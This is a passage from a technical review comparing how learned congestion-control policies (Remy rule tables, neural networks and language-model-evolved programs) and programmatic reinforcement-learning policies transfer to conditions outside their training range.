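Designing for a wide range of sender counts reduced performance more, because the right behaviour depends on how many senders share the link. A sender that shares a link with one other should take up spare capacity quickly. If a hundred senders do that, they overload the link, so a table that has to work for a hundred must be cautious even when the link is nearly empty.

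Surprisingly, across round-trip times from 1 to 300 milliseconds, a table built for 145 to 155 milliseconds worked about as well as one built for 50 to 250. Perhaps a search run at a single round-trip time produces rules that depend on that exact value, and a spread of ten milliseconds is enough to prevent this.

Some wrong assumptions about the network did little harm. On a path with two bottlenecks, a table designed for one bottleneck got 17% less throughput than a table designed for two, but still 7.2 times as much as CUBIC.

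All these tables have the same form, so the differences between them come from the training range. This is good evidence that the range matters, at least in simple simulated networks. It is weaker evidence about short rules, because Remy's tables can have well over a hundred rules, which gives them some capacity to memorise their training conditions.

### A table, a network and a program in one simulator

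Nguyen, Grant and Abraham, in *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control*, a Stanford student project from early 2026, compared three forms of policy directly. They used Remy's simulator with two senders, a 150-millisecond round trip and an unlimited queue, and tested each policy at 99 link speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps. The policies were:

- Remy tables, one built for exactly 15 Mbps and one for 4.7 to 47.4 Mbps;
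- a neural network with two layers of 256 units, trained at 15 Mbps;
- programs from AlphaCC, a search in which a language model rewrites code, as in PolicySmith.

All of them set the same three things as a Remy rule. The score was

log₂(throughput / capacity) − log₂(delay / lowest possible round-trip time).

A perfect controller scores 0, and a controller loses one point if its throughput halves or its delay doubles.

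None of the policies was best both inside and outside its training range. At 15 Mbps, the narrow Remy table did best, with the neural network slightly behind it and AlphaCC's program below both. At speeds close to 15 Mbps, the neural network did slightly better than the narrow table. At high speeds, the evolved code was far ahead. The steadiest program scored between −0.22 and −0.48 at every speed from 39 to 1,000 Mbps, while Remy's score fell as low as −1.88. If no packets were queueing, the program would be using 72% to 86% of the link, and Remy 27% at its lowest score. At low speeds, the evolved code's score jumped up and down between neighbouring speeds.

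The code may explain why it did well on fast links. Nguyen and colleagues read the final programs from eight searches, which had started from four very different kinds of program. All eight estimate how many packets are in flight by dividing the lowest round-trip time by the average time between acknowledgements. They enlarge the window in steps proportional to the square root of that number, and they space out packets according to the rate at which acknowledgements arrive. When a link is ten times as fast, acknowledgements can arrive ten times as often, and the program adjusts without a new rule. A Remy rule can't adjust in this way because it contains fixed numbers.

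In one of the programs, the step size stops growing at 144 packets in flight, or about 11.5 Mbps at this round-trip time. Above that speed, packet spacing probably matters more.

The comparison was not quite even, and some of the evolved code's advantage may come from its broader training. The language model received scores at six speeds from 4.7 to 47.4 Mbps, while the network trained at only one. Fifteen rounds of search did not improve on the starting programs when the language model also received a score at only one speed, 15 Mbps. The researchers trained only one network and one Remy table for each training condition, and had little computing time for the tables.

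The evolved programs could also store values between calls. In a separate test, programs with this memory scored −0.72 at 9.5 Mbps and −0.78 at 59.8 Mbps, compared with −2.54 and −1.92 for a program without it. At 2.4 Mbps, the program without memory did better, scoring −0.75 against −1.57. The test favoured the programs with memory, because their scores are averages over the best three of five programs, while the program without memory came from a single search.

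Even with the same weights, a neural network can transfer differently depending on how much randomness it uses to pick actions. When the researchers reduced that randomness after training, the network did worse at 15 Mbps but better on faster links.

### Do programs transfer better than networks?

The evidence for the claim that programs transfer better than neural networks comes largely from tasks outside networking. In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested a program and a neural driver in the TORCS racing simulator on four tracks not used in training. The program finished all four, while the neural driver crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. A year later, PROPEL's programs also crashed much less often than the neural driver on unfamiliar tracks, and its trees generally crashed at rates between the two.

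Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, made a more specific claim about tasks that repeat a manoeuvre. In their main example, a car has to get out of a parking space between two other cars. In a wide space one or two moves are enough, but in a tight one the car has to go back and forth many times. The policy is a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few modes and has a rule for leaving each:

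1. Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is within 0.31.
2. Drive backward and to the right until the car behind is within 0.33, then return to step 1.
3. Once the car can clear the space, drive forward and to the right to straighten up.

The state machine can repeat its loop any number of times, so one trained on wide spaces can also handle tighter ones. On four of six tasks, including this one, the state machines succeeded in every test run. The neural networks did well in training, but on all but two tasks they mostly failed in the harder test conditions. Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training.

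In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues repeated several of these experiments with different training for the networks. For TORCS, they changed the reward to favour slower driving. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete laps, and roughly 70% to 75% of those also finished each of the two new tracks. Of 15 trained on Aalborg, only four learned to complete laps, but all four finished both new tracks. A network that has learned to drive at full speed on a gentle track can't handle sharp bends, and the researchers suspect that the programs transferred well because their search never found such a fast policy. Networks can clearly transfer on this task, but the programs were still more dependable, since all three training runs produced a program that finished the new tracks.

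The claim that programs transfer better than networks failed more clearly on Karel's grids. Earlier networks saw the whole grid and did not transfer when it grew from 8 or 12 cells across to 100. Rajabpour and colleagues limited a simple network to what the programs could see, the cells next to the robot, and added the network's own previous action as an input. This network transferred to the large grids on most tasks. In a maze, for example, it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works at any size.

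The parking task was hard for both kinds of policy:

| | State machines (30) | Neural networks (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 | 6 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 | 0 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tests | 16% | 18% |

The repetition partly supports the original claim. The two state machines that were perfect in the training spaces were also perfect in the tighter ones, while none of the six networks that were perfect in training were. But two machines are weak evidence, and the state machines and networks had nearly equal average success rates in the tests. If only 2 machines in 30 are perfect, the best of five will be perfect about three times in ten, so the 2020 result was either somewhat lucky or came from better training than the repetition used.

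Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task that should favour programs, a maze with corridors so wide that following a wall no longer works. A language model wrote a program that searches the maze systematically using a queue of places to visit. The program solved every maze, including ones five times as wide as those in training, while networks with a learned memory solved about one in ten at either size. However, the program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, although the task was meant for an agent that senses only the cells around it. If the networks had only that limited view, the comparison has the same flaw the researchers found in the Karel experiments.

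There is other evidence that networks struggle with longer tasks. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, 2026) reports that language models found shortest paths on unfamiliar maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour et al., 2026 version; OOD means "out of distribution", or outside the training conditions) proposes two conditions for transfer. The controller's form must be able to express a policy that works in the new conditions, and the training or search must be able to find that policy. These two conditions explain the congestion control results better than the shortness of the controller does. AlphaCC's code can express "send in proportion to what the link delivers", while a Remy table can only approximate this rule with many separate rules. A neural network with suitable inputs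 can also express it, but training at a single link speed does not favor learning it.

### Rules that fit one range of speeds

A single Remy rule shows how a controller can fail outside the conditions it was built for. In slides from 2014, Winstein and Balakrishnan build a rule table for links of 10 to 20 Mbps with up to 16 senders, each active about half the time. The best single rule the search found for all situations multiplies the window by 0.9, adds 4 packets, and leaves at least 3.3 milliseconds between packets.

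The window settles at 40 packets, because 0.9 × 40 + 4 = 40. With packets of 1,500 bytes and a 150-millisecond round trip, that is 3.2 Mbps per sender. About four senders are typically active, so a fair share of a 15 Mbps link is 3.75 Mbps. The rule's rate is close to that, so it suits the networks it was built for. The table shows the same rule on other networks with an unlimited queue.

| Link speed | Active senders | Share of link used | Round-trip time |
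|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Mbps | 4 | 85% | 150 ms |
| 150 Mbps | 4 | 9% | 150 ms |
| 1.5 Mbps | 4 | 100% | 1,280 ms |
| 15 Mbps | 40 | 100% | 1,280 ms |

On the fast link, the senders leave 91% of the capacity unused. On the slow link, they keep 160 packets in flight, although 19 would be enough to fill the link, and the rest wait in the queue. Forty senders on the original link cause the same delay.

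Splitting the rule into many doesn't fully solve the problem. The last table on the slides has dozens of rules, but its shortest interval between packets is 1.8 milliseconds, so no sender can exceed 6.7 Mbps, even alone on a gigabit link.

Using ratios makes the controller less dependent on link speed, but doesn't remove the dependence entirely. The toy tree from the first section would keep raising its rate on a 150 Mbps link until the delay rose, as it should. But on a 1 Mbps link with a 20-millisecond round trip, a single waiting packet adds 12 milliseconds. This raises the latency ratio to 1.6, so the tree cuts its rate by 5% whenever a packet is waiting.

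### A wrong guess about the link

A controller can also hold several sets of rules and choose between them, but then it may choose the wrong set. The branched version of SymbolicPCC, for example, always picks one of its four trees, even on the many links that none of them covers.

Different links can also produce similar measurements. Suppose a sender transmits at 31.25 Mbps on the 30 Mbps example link with a ten-packet queue. It loses 4% of its packets, and the delay hardly changes because the queue is short. One of SymbolicPCC's contexts covers slow links that lose 4% to 5% of packets at random, where sending more slowly doesn't reduce the loss rate. If the sender picked the tree for that context, it might keep overloading the link.

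Sharan and colleagues added a record of recent choices to prevent erratic jumps, but this record could also delay a correct change. When a phone moves from fast Wi-Fi to a weak mobile signal, the right choice may well be to jump from one end of the list to the other.

A neural policy can also infer its conditions from recent history. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) trained a single policy for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that could drive 100 unfamiliar vehicles without being told their properties. Memory therefore seems to help both symbolic and neural policies, as long as the history is enough to tell the conditions apart.

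### Other senders on the link

The right sending rate also depends on which algorithms the other senders use. Sivaraman and colleagues built two Remy tables for a link of about 10 Mbps with a 100-millisecond round trip. They designed the "TCP-naive" table for a network where every sender uses that table, and the "TCP-aware" table for one where the other sender uses AIMD half the time.

Two senders using the naive table had 55% less queueing delay than two using the aware table, with about the same throughput. Against an AIMD sender, the naive table didn't get its fair share. AIMD fills the queue, which adds up to 200 milliseconds of delay on this link, and a sender that tries to keep delays short slows down well before the delay gets that long. The aware table got its fair share of about 5 Mbps against AIMD, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the naive table.

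An engineer can't turn one table into the other just by making it more aggressive, because the aware table builds longer queues than the naive one when there is no TCP traffic but shorter queues when there is.

Two Remy tables can also interfere with each other. One experiment paired a table designed mainly for high throughput with one designed mainly for low delay. When the two were designed separately and shared a link, the low-delay sender had very long delays. Designing them together fixed most of this, but it reduced the high-throughput sender's throughput, even on links shared only by senders of that type.

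Training alongside other algorithms therefore helps, but only if the designer knows which ones the controller will share a network with. The TCP-aware table was trained against AIMD, but many senders today use CUBIC or BBR, which react differently to losses and delay.
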